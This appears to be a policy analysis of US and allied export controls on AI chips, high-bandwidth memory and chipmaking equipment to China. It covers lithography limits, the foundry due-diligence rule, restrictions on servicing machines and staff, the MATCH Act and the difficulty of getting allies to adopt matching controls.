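BIS restricted exports of AI processors to China, but it allowed most sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until December 2024. Huawei bought HBM abroad, mostly from Samsung, for its Ascend chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has estimated that HBM accounts for about half the cost of making an Nvidia AI chip.

The December rule introduced a new measure for HBM:

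Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

Area matters because there is little room around a processor, so designers cannot make up for slow stacks by adding many more. CSIS puts the threshold for the country-wide ban at 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A typical stack of HBM2, a type from 2016, transfers 256 gigabytes per second and covers about 92 square millimetres, for a density of 2.8. Its successor, HBM2e, transfers about 460 gigabytes per second from 110 square millimetres, for a density of 4.2. BIS therefore presumes it will deny licences for HBM2e and everything newer, whether the buyer is in China or is a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam. Suppliers can still send HBM2 to China, but only directly to the final user, who may not use it for AI. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, a licence exception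 also covers some shipments involving American or certain allied-owned companies in countries of concern.

The control applies to HBM sold as a separate part. Once a manufacturer has attached the memory to a processor, BIS judges the product by the processor's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, which uses HBM3, to Chinese companies that could no longer buy HBM3 for their own chips. The rule gave Nvidia an advantage over Huawei in the Chinese market.

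Chinese companies had time to prepare for the HBM controls. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that the controls were likely, and by early August the companies had begun stockpiling HBM on a large scale. Exporters did not have to comply until 31 December.

The stockpile will eventually run out, so the effect of the control depends on whether Chinese firms can make HBM themselves. Changxin began buying equipment to make HBM in February 2024, after American commentators suggested that HBM would be a logical next target for export controls. Its total memory capacity grew from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. The lack of EUV machines holds back memory makers less than processor makers. Micron, for example, was competitive without EUV and planned to start using it only in 2025. CSIS criticised BIS for leaving Changxin off the Entity List and for creating a licence exception that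 could help XMC, Huawei's main partner for making HBM.

BIS also had trouble defining an advanced memory factory. In December 2024 it based the definition on an industry roadmap. A month later, it acknowledged that the roadmap described a theoretical model and that equivalent chips from real factories fell outside the limits. It raised the maximum memory cell area from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres, which brought those factories under the definition.

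### Two lists of equipment

BIS divides chipmaking equipment into two main groups. Machines that only advanced factories need require a licence for anywhere in China. Machines that can make both advanced and ordinary chips require one only for certain named companies or for factories that make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) sets out the technical boundary between the groups:

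| | Controlled for all of China | Controlled for named firms and advanced factories |
|---|---|---|
| Main list entries | 3B001, 3B002 | 3B993, 3B994 |
| Optical lithography | EUV and newer deep-ultraviolet machines | Older deep-ultraviolet machines |
| Nanoimprint lithography (pressing a pattern onto the wafer) | Alignment error below 1.5 nanometres | Alignment error of 1.5 to 4 nanometres |
| Etching for memory | Fast, uniform etching of holes for stacking chips | Etching of deep, narrow holes for memory cells |

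Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports that the December 2024 rule added controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software tools. But the same rule moved seven kinds of equipment from the country-wide list to the narrower one, including annealing machines, which heat the wafer to change its electrical properties, and some older lithography machines. BIS explained that factories making ordinary chips had established uses for this equipment. A country-wide ban would have stopped sales to those factories too, and BIS wanted to restrict advanced production "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains".

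The narrower control's weakness is that a supplier cannot tell from a machine which chips it will make. A Chinese company might order an etching machine for a plant making 28-nanometre chips, which BIS does not treat as advanced. The same machine can often make 7-nanometre chips, and the company can move it to another production line once it is in China. SemiAnalysis alleged that SMIC had done this with machines from most of the big suppliers, and that some people at those suppliers might have known. CSIS called the claims provocative but inferred that the US government gave them some credence, because BIS added eight red flags in December 2024. One is an order for advanced equipment from a factory that does not make advanced chips.

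Controls on named firms can fail even when BIS names the right company. BIS put Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese memory maker, on the Entity List in December 2022. Industry sources told CSIS that the company still obtained most of the American equipment it wanted through shell companies and its subsidiary XMC, which BIS did not list for another two years. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have covered affiliates of listed firms automatically, but suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

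### Printing fine patterns with older machines

Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines are the most important equipment in the narrower group. The best of them, known as immersion machines, shine light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a thin layer of water, which sharpens the image. A standard formula gives the narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

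Line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture describes the range of angles from which the optics can gather light, and reaches 1.35 in immersion machines. The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines. The narrowest line is therefore about 36 nanometres wide, and with gaps of the same width, the pattern repeats every 72 nanometres. The densest wiring in TSMC's 7-nanometre process repeats every 40 nanometres. An EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 0.33, can in theory print lines about 10 nanometres wide.

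Multiple patterning gets around this limit by splitting a dense pattern into sparser ones. The factory prints every second line, then prints the missing lines in the gaps. Each exposure is within the machine's capability, but the finished pattern is twice as dense. Four exposures can double the density again. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 without any EUV machines.

Every extra exposure takes machine time and requires more etching and cleaning. The factory must also align each pattern with the previous one to within a few nanometres. Errors reduce the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If each extra exposure spoiled 1% of the chips, 30 extra exposures would spoil about a quarter.

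The American Enterprise Institute study estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. The estimate is rough because it relies on a March 2025 report by TechPowerUp, a hardware news site. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 60%, a figure assumed here for illustration, each working SMIC chip would cost more than four times as much as TSMC's at a 20% yield. SMIC and Huawei have been willing to pay such a price because Huawei cannot legally buy advanced chips from TSMC without a licence.

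BIS has tried to make multiple patterning harder by controlling equipment used alongside lithography machines. The December 2024 rule covered machines that deposit the hard carbon masks used in the process and instruments that help align successive patterns. In January 2025, BIS added parts, software and technology for improving the resolution or alignment of DUV machines. Officials told CSIS that the equipment controls aimed at multiple patterning would have the most effect once allies also adopted them.

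### How many chips the older machines could make

Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute estimated China's capacity from ASML's sales. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, including 129 immersion machines. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of immersion sales, which Fedasiuk and Torres took to mean about 90 machines, worth $5–7 billion. A machine running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour would make 2.4 million passes a year. They assumed that multiple patterning takes one and a half to two times as much immersion-machine time per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV, and concluded that the 90 machines could support several million 7-nanometre wafers.

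That figure is best read as an upper limit. Ninety machines making 2.4 million passes each would make 216 million passes in total, enough for 2.7 million wafers if each wafer needed 80 passes on these machines, before any repeats. Using simpler machines for the less demanding layers would raise the total, while repeated exposures and maintenance would lower it. More seriously, the estimate treats all 90 machines as available for advanced processors, although Chinese makers of memory and ordinary chips also buy immersion machines.

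Actual output has been much lower. SMIC once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, but in late 2024 CSIS found that it was still making only in the low tens of thousands. At 20,000 a month, it would make 240,000 a year, around a tenth of the newer study's estimate of what one year's machine purchases could support. The CSIS figure is older and measures production rather than potential output, so both estimates can be right.

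Fedasiuk and Torres expect China's existing DUV machines to be able to print the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei wants in 2026. If 80 large dies fit on a wafer and one in five works, Huawei needs 100,000 wafers, well below even the lower figure. This suggests that the number of lithography machines is not the main limit on Huawei's AI chips, although poor yields, demand from SMIC's other customers and a shortage of HBM could still limit production.

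The American Enterprise Institute study proposes that Congress require lithography machines to be controlled by their capabilities, using measures such as wavelength, aperture and alignment accuracy. BIS would then not have to judge whether a buyer was honest about its plans. Current rules already use technical thresholds for newer machines. According to CSIS, the country-wide control starts at about the level of ASML's NXT:2000i, while most of the machines in the study's estimate belong to the older NXT:1980 series. In practice, the proposal would lower an existing threshold to cover the older machines.

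Fedasiuk and Torres also want a presumption of denial for advanced lithography exports to all of China, and they want the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same policy. If diplomacy failed, Washington could use the foreign direct product rule against Dutch machines that contain American parts, such as light sources from ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer. Finally, they propose stopping ASML from servicing capable machines already in China.

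By the study's estimates, limits on servicing would matter most in the short term, because China already has enough machines to meet Huawei's 2026 target. A ban on new sales would mainly limit later growth. It would also be costly for ASML, whose sales to China came to nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue.

### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Even if China could not buy complete machines, its toolmakers could still import parts and assemble machines at home. Fedasiuk and Torres consider this a real risk but argue that assembling a lithography machine from parts is much harder than buying one. They would control complete machines first and add vital components later.

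One example in the American Enterprise Institute study suggests that limits on components are more urgent than limits on complete machines. The study says SMIC has been testing an immersion machine designed for 28-nanometre chips to make 7-nanometre ones, and uses this to show that China can adapt exported machines. But the news report it cites describes the machine as Chinese-made. Limits on imported optics, valves or power supplies might affect such a machine, but stricter limits on ASML's exports would not.

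The United States has controlled many of these parts, but in December 2024 CSIS warned that US allies had no comparable controls on selling components to Chinese toolmakers. A Chinese company that lost an American supplier could therefore look for one in Japan or Europe. BIS responded partly by adding 140 companies to the Entity List that month, most of them Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. In January 2025 it also extended the narrower equipment entries to cover specially designed components and accessories.

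The foreign direct product rule now reaches far into the trade in chipmaking equipment. If a foreign-made machine contains even one chip, the exporter must check whether US controls apply, because American equipment probably helped make that chip. CSIS pointed out that in 2024 the rule could have covered virtually every chipmaking machine in the world, including a Chinese machine built entirely with Chinese chips. The rule is aimed at companies in the United States and allied countries, which have more to lose from a penalty than Chinese toolmakers, whom Washington does not expect to obey. Parts are harder to control than complete machines, since many have other industrial uses and pass through distributors before they reach a toolmaker.

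### TSMC and Huawei

Until 2025, Huawei seems to have gained more from foreign foundries than from old lithography machines. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a processor die made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B. The order had reportedly come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. In November the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips for AI applications to China, but Huawei had already built up a large stock. According to the American Enterprise Institute study, most of the roughly 800,000 Ascend-class chips that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 came from TSMC wafers.

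A foundry has limited means of detecting such an order. The customer supplies the design and states how fast the chip will be. Contracts can prevent the foundry from analysing the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds. A customer could also order dies just below the limit and have another company combine them in one package.

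### The foundry due diligence rule

In January 2025, two months after the order to TSMC, BIS shifted the burden of proof. It now presumes that any logic chip made with 16/14-nanometre technology or newer is a data-centre chip covered by paragraph a of the chip entry. The presumption applies when a foundry, or a company that packages and tests chips for others, exports the chip. The exporter must then follow the licence requirements for AI chips unless it can rebut the presumption in one of these ways:

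- The designer is on BIS's approved list or has "authorised" status. The original list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and give the foundry information that it reports to BIS every quarter.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
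- One of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and confirms that it is within the same limits.

BIS chose transistor counts because a foundry can estimate them without knowing what a chip does. The foundry multiplies the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre by the area of the die. At 90 million per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a 300-square-millimetre die has 27 billion transistors, which is below the rule's limit. Two of these dies in one package exceed it, with 54 billion, about as many as Nvidia's A100. BIS expected the rule to produce only 375 more licence applications a year, since approved and authorised designers account for most of the foundries' business.

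Under the transistor limits, a Chinese firm could still set up a front company in Southeast Asia to design chips, keep each chip below the limit and order from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the ways of rebutting the presumption for designers that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in places where AI chips need a licence. Those places include the five countries added that month. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean trade newspaper, these designers can no longer rely on either transistor test. Only approved or authorised status can still exempt them.

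Designers with a parent company in China cannot obtain either status. A Chinese phone maker that wants TSMC to produce a processor with 15 billion transistors therefore appears to need a licence, although the chip would previously have passed the transistor test. A small Singaporean designer can apply for approval but must wait for BIS to decide. South Korean companies may also lose business, because Samsung's foundry and the six South Korean firms on the approved packaging list could previously use the transistor tests to ship such customers' chips quickly.

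Sophgo was openly a Chinese company, so the November rule would have required a licence for its order regardless of how many transistors its chips had. A front company with a Taiwanese address and hidden Chinese owners would be harder to catch. Since April 2026, the 2025 rule has required such a company to apply to BIS for approval, but the company can hold authorised status for 180 days after applying. During that time, the foundry has to rely largely on a vetting form, with questions such as whether the customer seems to be overpaying or has listed a freight forwarder as the final destination.

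## Restrictions on maintenance, technical help and expertise

A Chinese factory that has bought a foreign lithography machine still depends on the company that made it. Lasers wear out, gases run low and settings drift, so the machine needs replacement parts, software updates and recalibration. The American Enterprise Institute study says immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does it on site. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron also keep full-time staff at customers' plants to swap parts and prevent breakdowns, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 newsletter analysis. Toolmakers' engineers also help customers fine-tune their manufacturing processes. Withholding this help could reduce output from machines that reached China before the export controls took effect.

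### The US Persons Rule

The main US control on maintenance and technical help is the US Persons Rule, section 744.6 of the export regulations. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. An engineer in Shanghai with a green card has to obey it, but a Dutch colleague there without one does not.

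The rule began as a control on weapons work. Without a licence, a US person may not knowingly support certain foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, or military intelligence in China and some other countries. Support includes shipping goods or arranging their shipment, even if the goods are entirely foreign, and doing any work that the person knows may help. BIS can already control an American spare part as an export, so the rule matters most when a US person supplies or installs a part that other US controls do not cover.

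In October 2022 BIS extended the rule to advanced chip production. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does not list chipmaking among the activities of Americans that the government must control, so BIS relied on its power to notify US persons that an activity "could involve" support for weapons. It argued in the Federal Register that advanced chips help China model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles, and that military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell which chips will serve those purposes. An American helping an advanced Chinese chip plant would therefore need a licence even if nobody could tell what the chips were for.

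Allen and Goldston call this a novel judgment. BIS did not have to show that any particular plant supplied a weapons programme, and it could use similar reasoning to restrict help to many other advanced industries in China.

The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the government's online text of the rule, sets out three activities that needed a licence as of August 2026. All three involve goods outside the other US export controls:

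- Supplying or servicing anything that the person knows a Chinese-owned plant will use to make chips, if the plant makes advanced chips.
- Supplying or servicing chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology of the kinds on the control list for a Chinese-owned chip plant, if the person does not know whether it makes advanced chips.
- Supplying certain advanced chipmaking equipment to anyone in China, for any purpose. Servicing this equipment needs a licence only at a plant that makes advanced chips.

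The rule covers managers who authorise a shipment, people who deliver the goods and engineers who service them, but not clerks who only prepare the paperwork. It also excludes packaging and testing that do not change a chip's technology level. BIS usually applies a presumption of denial to licence applications, but it reviews them case by case if, for example, an unrestricted product could do the same job.

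### The withdrawal of American staff

The extension took effect on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS announced it. That week the big American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research withdrew employees from Yangtze Memory or prepared to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. ASML was still working out which plants the restriction affected, according to a memo to its US managers that the South China Morning Post obtained. Applied Materials expected the new regulations as a whole to cut its sales that quarter by about $400 million, or roughly 6% of what it would otherwise have sold, S&P Global reported.

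Chinese companies also lost their own American employees. Yangtze Memory let several core employees with US citizenship resign, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions* (2022), citing the Financial Times. Evertiq, an electronics trade site, relayed reports of resignations at Changxin and noted that many senior people at Chinese chip firms were born in China and held US passports or green cards. Some could stay by giving up their US citizenship, as Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, later did.

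The loss of official American support evidently did not stop advanced production. SMIC's shares fell 9.3% in three days, and a Bloomberg analyst halved his estimate of its 2023 growth, but SMIC was still making 7-nanometre chips two years later. One of Bloomberg's sources had predicted that Yangtze Memory could keep some lines running on stockpiled parts, and shell companies later supplied it with American equipment. However, ASML and Tokyo Electron went on servicing their machines, so this was a limited test of withdrawing support.

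### The exemption for allied companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the rule in October 2023. A commenter had pointed out that American and allied controls on services grew out of the same decades-old effort against weapons proliferation. The commenter said that no ally had told its citizens that helping an advanced chip plant could in itself amount to helping a weapons programme. BIS replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that it did not want to make it unduly hard for Americans to work for companies in closely allied countries.

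The rule now exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in partner countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. The exemption does not cover American companies themselves. An American employee of ASML can therefore repair a lithography machine at SMIC without a licence under this rule, while Applied Materials cannot do the same for its own machines. An American whom SMIC employs directly needs a licence. Freelancers may need one for some clients but not others.

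### Engineers from allied countries

Allen and Goldston surveyed the laws of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan for CSIS in 2025. All six controlled services, but only for work related to weapons of mass destruction, and none counted advanced chipmaking as such work. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, had warned the Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to export "items and services that U.S. competitor companies cannot".

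They were still doing so in 2026. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron could service lithography, deposition and etching machines even in Chinese plants known to make advanced chips. It says that servicing in China brings in as much as 25% of a company's income, but that figure is too high for ASML, whose total business with Chinese customers is about a fifth of its revenue, according to IO+. American toolmakers still have reason to complain, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with them.

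Chinese companies can also hire foreign engineers. Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who held senior research posts at TSMC and then worked for Samsung, became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017 and led its work on advanced manufacturing. A Taiwanese or Korean engineer with no American ties can take such a job without BIS's permission.

South Korea and Taiwan restrict some of this help through other laws. South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology lets the government block transfers that would harm Korean companies' competitiveness, even without a link to weapons. An American industry association quoted by Allen and Goldston says Seoul has used the law "on numerous occasions" to stop transfers to mainland China. Korean prosecutors also pursue individuals, and in February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in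 prison for leaking memory technology to Changxin.

Taiwan limits what its companies and citizens may do for the Chinese chip industry. Since 2022, its National Security Act has made it a crime to pass "core" technologies to China, punishable by up to 12 years in prison.

These laws mainly protect secrets. They can stop an engineer from taking a Samsung recipe to Changxin, but they are poorly suited to stopping a technician from replacing a worn valve using ordinary professional skill. They also have no effect on the Dutch and Japanese companies that service most of the foreign lithography machines in China.

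### The servicing ban in the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would restrict servicing based on the plant where it takes place, regardless of the engineer's nationality. Under the US House draft from spring 2026, the administration would first ask allies to require licences for servicing at certain Chinese plants and to deny those licences. If an ally did not do so within 150 days, the United States would impose the requirement itself. Officials could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days.

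The draft defines servicing to include remote work as well as visits, so an ASML engineer in the Netherlands could not help a customer in Shanghai fix a fault over the phone. The definition covers installation, calibration, repair, training, software updates, troubleshooting and sharing good maintenance practice.

The ban would cover Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips and any plant that SMIC, Changxin, Yangtze Memory, Huawei or Hua Hong owns or has ever owned. SMIC could not avoid it by saying that a production line makes 28-nanometre chips. But the ban would also affect plants that really make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, which the US Persons Rule mostly does not cover.

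The draft exempts existing plants owned by companies from outside China and other countries of concern. The December defence bill includes the same exemption, which protects Samsung's and SK's Chinese plants, according to *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) in the Busan newspaper 부산일보. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, says the bill would still press allies to stop maintaining machines at Chinese chip plants.

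### How long the machines would last

ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the affected machines would be inoperable within a year, but it does not name the experts or explain how they reached that estimate. The six-month maintenance interval is only a guide to when a factory would first miss a service, since a machine can run past that point with more faults and less precision.

ChinaTalk itself doubts that the plants would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, directly or through subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, Chinese factories could hire the same people, probably at higher pay. But they would lose the specialists ASML sends from abroad for harder jobs.

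Parts would be harder to replace. A deep-ultraviolet machine gets its light from an excimer laser, which wears out and usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. ChinaTalk finds the bill vague on whether the two companies could keep delivering lasers. The House draft seems fairly clear that they could not, because it would bar shipping the listed plants any product subject to US jurisdiction, including a foreign product containing a chip made with American technology. It is less clear whether Washington would enforce that against a Japanese supplier. Chinese factories might also turn to Beijing RSLaser, a domestic laser maker, or to unauthorised vendors selling copied parts.

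The outcome would depend on the type of machine. Chinese etching and deposition equipment is already close to what advanced production needs, though Chinese toolmakers would struggle to replace a whole fleet quickly. China has no comparable substitute for ASML's lithography machines, and ChinaTalk thinks losing them could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

However, China could lose many of its lithography machines and still have enough for Huawei's 2026 target. On the assumptions used earlier, that target would take about 100,000 wafers, or 10 million lithography passes if each wafer needed 100. A machine running at a third of its theoretical speed makes about 800,000 passes a year, so 13 machines could do the work. Chinese companies bought around 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone and could strip some of them for parts to keep others running.

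Poor calibration might therefore hurt Huawei sooner than breakdowns would. Multiple patterning depends on precise alignment, and a fall in yield from 20% to 10% would double the wafers needed for the same output of working chips. A servicing ban seems more likely to raise costs and reduce output over several years than to close the plants within a year.

### Objections to restricting services

A servicing ban would also remove some of the few outsiders who see what Chinese chip plants are doing. In 2023 a commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese foundries might resell production lines to makers of military products. BIS replied that, among other safeguards, equipment exporters typically have staff on site. An engineer who calibrates a machine every week can often tell whether the customer is using it to make 28-nanometre or 7-nanometre chips, which a signed declaration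 cannot prove.

But this helps BIS only if the engineer reports it, and toolmakers have little commercial reason to inform on a good customer. SemiAnalysis has alleged that some suppliers' staff might have known about SMIC's diversion of machines. If true, this suggests that having people on site is a weak safeguard.

Another worry is that a ban would build up the Chinese service industry. Local firms would gain trained engineers and captive customers, and people who learned to repair ASML's machines without its help would be useful to companies trying to build their own lithography machines. ChinaTalk considers the general argument about Chinese self-reliance weak. The argument is probably strongest for etching and deposition, where Chinese suppliers are nearly ready to take over. For lithography, the immediate loss to Chinese factories looks larger than what they would learn.

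ASML would lose business whether or not the ban worked. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk, but that figure covers a ban on selling machines as well as servicing them. Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable".

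The controls also limit where individuals can work. Under the US Persons Rule, two engineers with the same job at Yangtze Memory can have different legal duties because one of them became a US citizen. They may not know whether the rule applies to their plant. Companies told BIS in 2023 that they could not always identify which plants made advanced chips, that two exporters could reach different conclusions about the same customer, and that some would give up lawful business to be safe. BIS agreed that it was better to name companies on the Entity List where possible, but said the list would never be complete.

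The MATCH Act would require officials to send Congress a list of covered plants. Publishing the list could reduce the confusion. The Act would also extend the restrictions to many more people, including Chinese engineers who work for ASML in China. Those engineers could no longer service the listed plants for ASML, but they could resign and do the same work for a Chinese employer.

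## Why allies matter and how their controls could be aligned

US law bars American companies from selling some machines to China and from doing some work in Chinese chip plants, but Dutch and Japanese companies can still do both. To close these gaps, the United States has to either persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to tighten their controls or override their laws itself. It has tried both, and the MATCH Act would make the override automatic if diplomacy failed.

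### The argument for coordination

Officials call a product a "chokepoint" when few companies make it and buyers cannot quickly replace it. No country holds every chokepoint in AI chips, and even ASML depends on Carl Zeiss in Germany for the optics in its most advanced machines. Allen and Goldston cite an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that a typical chip's inputs could cross borders 70 or more times before the chip reaches a customer.

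If only one country bans sales, companies in other countries can take the orders. Suppose Applied Materials is barred from selling SMIC a deposition machine but Tokyo Electron is allowed to sell it a similar one. SMIC gets its machine after some delay, and Applied Materials loses revenue that would have paid for research. After the US introduced controls in October 2022, a US official told Reuters that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

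This argument is stronger for some products than for others. Nvidia has had no foreign rival of equal standing, so Chinese buyers cut off from its chips by an American ban cannot simply turn to a Dutch or Japanese supplier. They could replace American etching and deposition machines with good Japanese ones. The United States makes no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so a ban on American exports of them would achieve nothing.

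When one government imposes controls and others take months to follow, Chinese companies can use the delay to buy what they need from the slower countries. Machines bought in that period may keep working for years after the other governments act.

American officials cannot inspect a Dutch warehouse or seize a shipment in Yokohama without local help, and they often depend on foreign governments and companies to learn that a sale has taken place. The United States could, in principle, apply the foreign direct product rule to everyone without first negotiating with allies, and on paper the rule already covers nearly all chipmaking equipment. But an allied government that regards the rule as illegitimate has little reason to help enforce it.

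### Chinese equipment purchases in 2023

The Netherlands and Japan announced in March 2023 that they would restrict advanced chipmaking equipment, about five months after the United States did. Japan began enforcing its controls in July and the Netherlands in September. Chinese buyers therefore had several months to place orders after learning that restrictions were coming.

They appear to have used them. A Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by Allen and Goldston, found that China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, an increase of 72%. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

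Some of this growth would probably have happened anyway. Chinese companies were also buying machines to expand production of ordinary chips, which the figures include, and nobody knows what they would have ordered without the warning. But even part of the increase could matter. The extra $2.1 billion would pay for about 30 immersion lithography machines at the prices implied by the American Enterprise Institute study. If half the money had gone on such machines, China would have gained about 15. On the assumptions used earlier, 13 might be enough for Huawei to meet its 2026 production target.

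### Japan's controls on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted trade partners and began requiring individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals there. Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to clean and etch wafers, and South Korean companies depended heavily on Japanese suppliers.

According to a 2023 World Bank analysis cited by Allen and Goldston, Japanese companies responded by moving production of the controlled chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Its controls covered only exports from Japan, so they didn't apply to chemicals that Japanese companies made in South Korea.

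The case supports coordination less than it first appears to. No foreign competitor took the sales, and the only other government whose help would have mattered was South Korea's, which was the target. Japan needed controls that applied to its technology abroad more than it needed allies. Chemical production is also easier to move than lithography machine assembly, so the case is a better guide to materials and components, which a supplier might make in a third country to avoid controls at home.

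America's partners sometimes use export controls against each other. A government that has faced such controls may hesitate to join a system in which another member can cut off its supplies.

### The limits of the Wassenaar Arrangement

The obvious place for allies to coordinate would be the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has set common controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods since 1996. Its members agree on a list of sensitive items, but each applies it through its own laws and decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Three other regimes cover nuclear goods, missile technology, and chemical and biological materials. Most allied export control systems grew out of these four regimes, whose main purpose is to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction (WMD).

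Every Wassenaar member must approve an addition to the control list, and additions can usually be made only once a year. Allen and Goldston say that adding a new item can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances. The United States issued three major versions of its chip controls in the 26 months between October 2022 and December 2024. At that pace, Nvidia would have been two product designs past the 2022 thresholds by the time Wassenaar adopted them.

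Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and can veto any proposal. The European Commission has complained that Russia "blocked the adoption of important controls on emerging technologies". Since invading Ukraine, Russia has had even less reason to help Western governments restrict exports to China.

Even without Russia, Wassenaar members could agree that a lithography machine is sensitive, but they could not use the arrangement to ban its sale to China in particular. The founding document says that the arrangement will not be "directed against any state or group of states". Many allied governments' national systems also tend not to single out countries.

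Some members have begun working around these limits. In an informal approach known as "Wassenaar minus one", like-minded countries try to adopt matching controls on items that the full membership has not listed. This avoids the Russian veto, but each government still has to find a basis for the controls in its own law and decide when to impose them.

### The arrangement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

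The most important agreement outside Wassenaar is one the United States reportedly reached with the Netherlands and Japan in early 2023. The three governments have not published its terms, so outsiders have to infer them from what the governments did next. Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment under a 1949 trade law. The Netherlands issued its own equipment regulation in June 2023 under Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, which lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights.

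Neither government said that it was targeting China. Yasutoshi Nishimura, Japan's trade minister, told reporters, "We do not have one particular country in mind." His Dutch counterpart, Liesje Schreinemacher, said her country's policy was "country-neutral" and that officials weighed the product, its use, the buyer and the destination in each case.

Allen and Goldston call the arrangement a breakthrough but list several ways it fell short of the American controls. It left out the services of Dutch and Japanese citizens and had no counterpart to the Entity List. It also had no specific controls on supplies for making chipmaking equipment in China, so a Japanese valve maker could still sell to a Chinese toolmaker. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial, so two countries can require a licence for the same machine and still reach opposite decisions on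 the same buyer.

In the first three quarters of 2024, about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment still went to China. This shows how much trade the arrangement left open, but it does not mean Japan's controls had failed, since Chinese plants were also buying equipment for ordinary chips, and Japan had never intended to stop those sales.

The Netherlands and Japan later expanded their controls. The Netherlands brought more deep-ultraviolet lithography machines under its licensing system in September 2024 and announced controls on measuring and testing equipment in January 2025. Japan added some electron microscopes and technology for a newer type of transistor in September 2024, then proposed adding 21 more items in January 2025.

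### What allied laws allow

In their March 2025 survey, Allen and Goldston reviewed the export control laws of the main supplier countries. The table summarises the powers they found, with US powers for comparison.

| | List-based | End-user | End-use | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Can add items alone, single out China and cover foreign-made goods | Entity List and other lists | WMD, military uses, advanced chipmaking | WMD, military intelligence, advanced chipmaking |
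| Netherlands | EU list; can add items alone | None; needs EU sanctions | WMD, military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
| Germany | EU list and a national list | None; needs EU sanctions | WMD, military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
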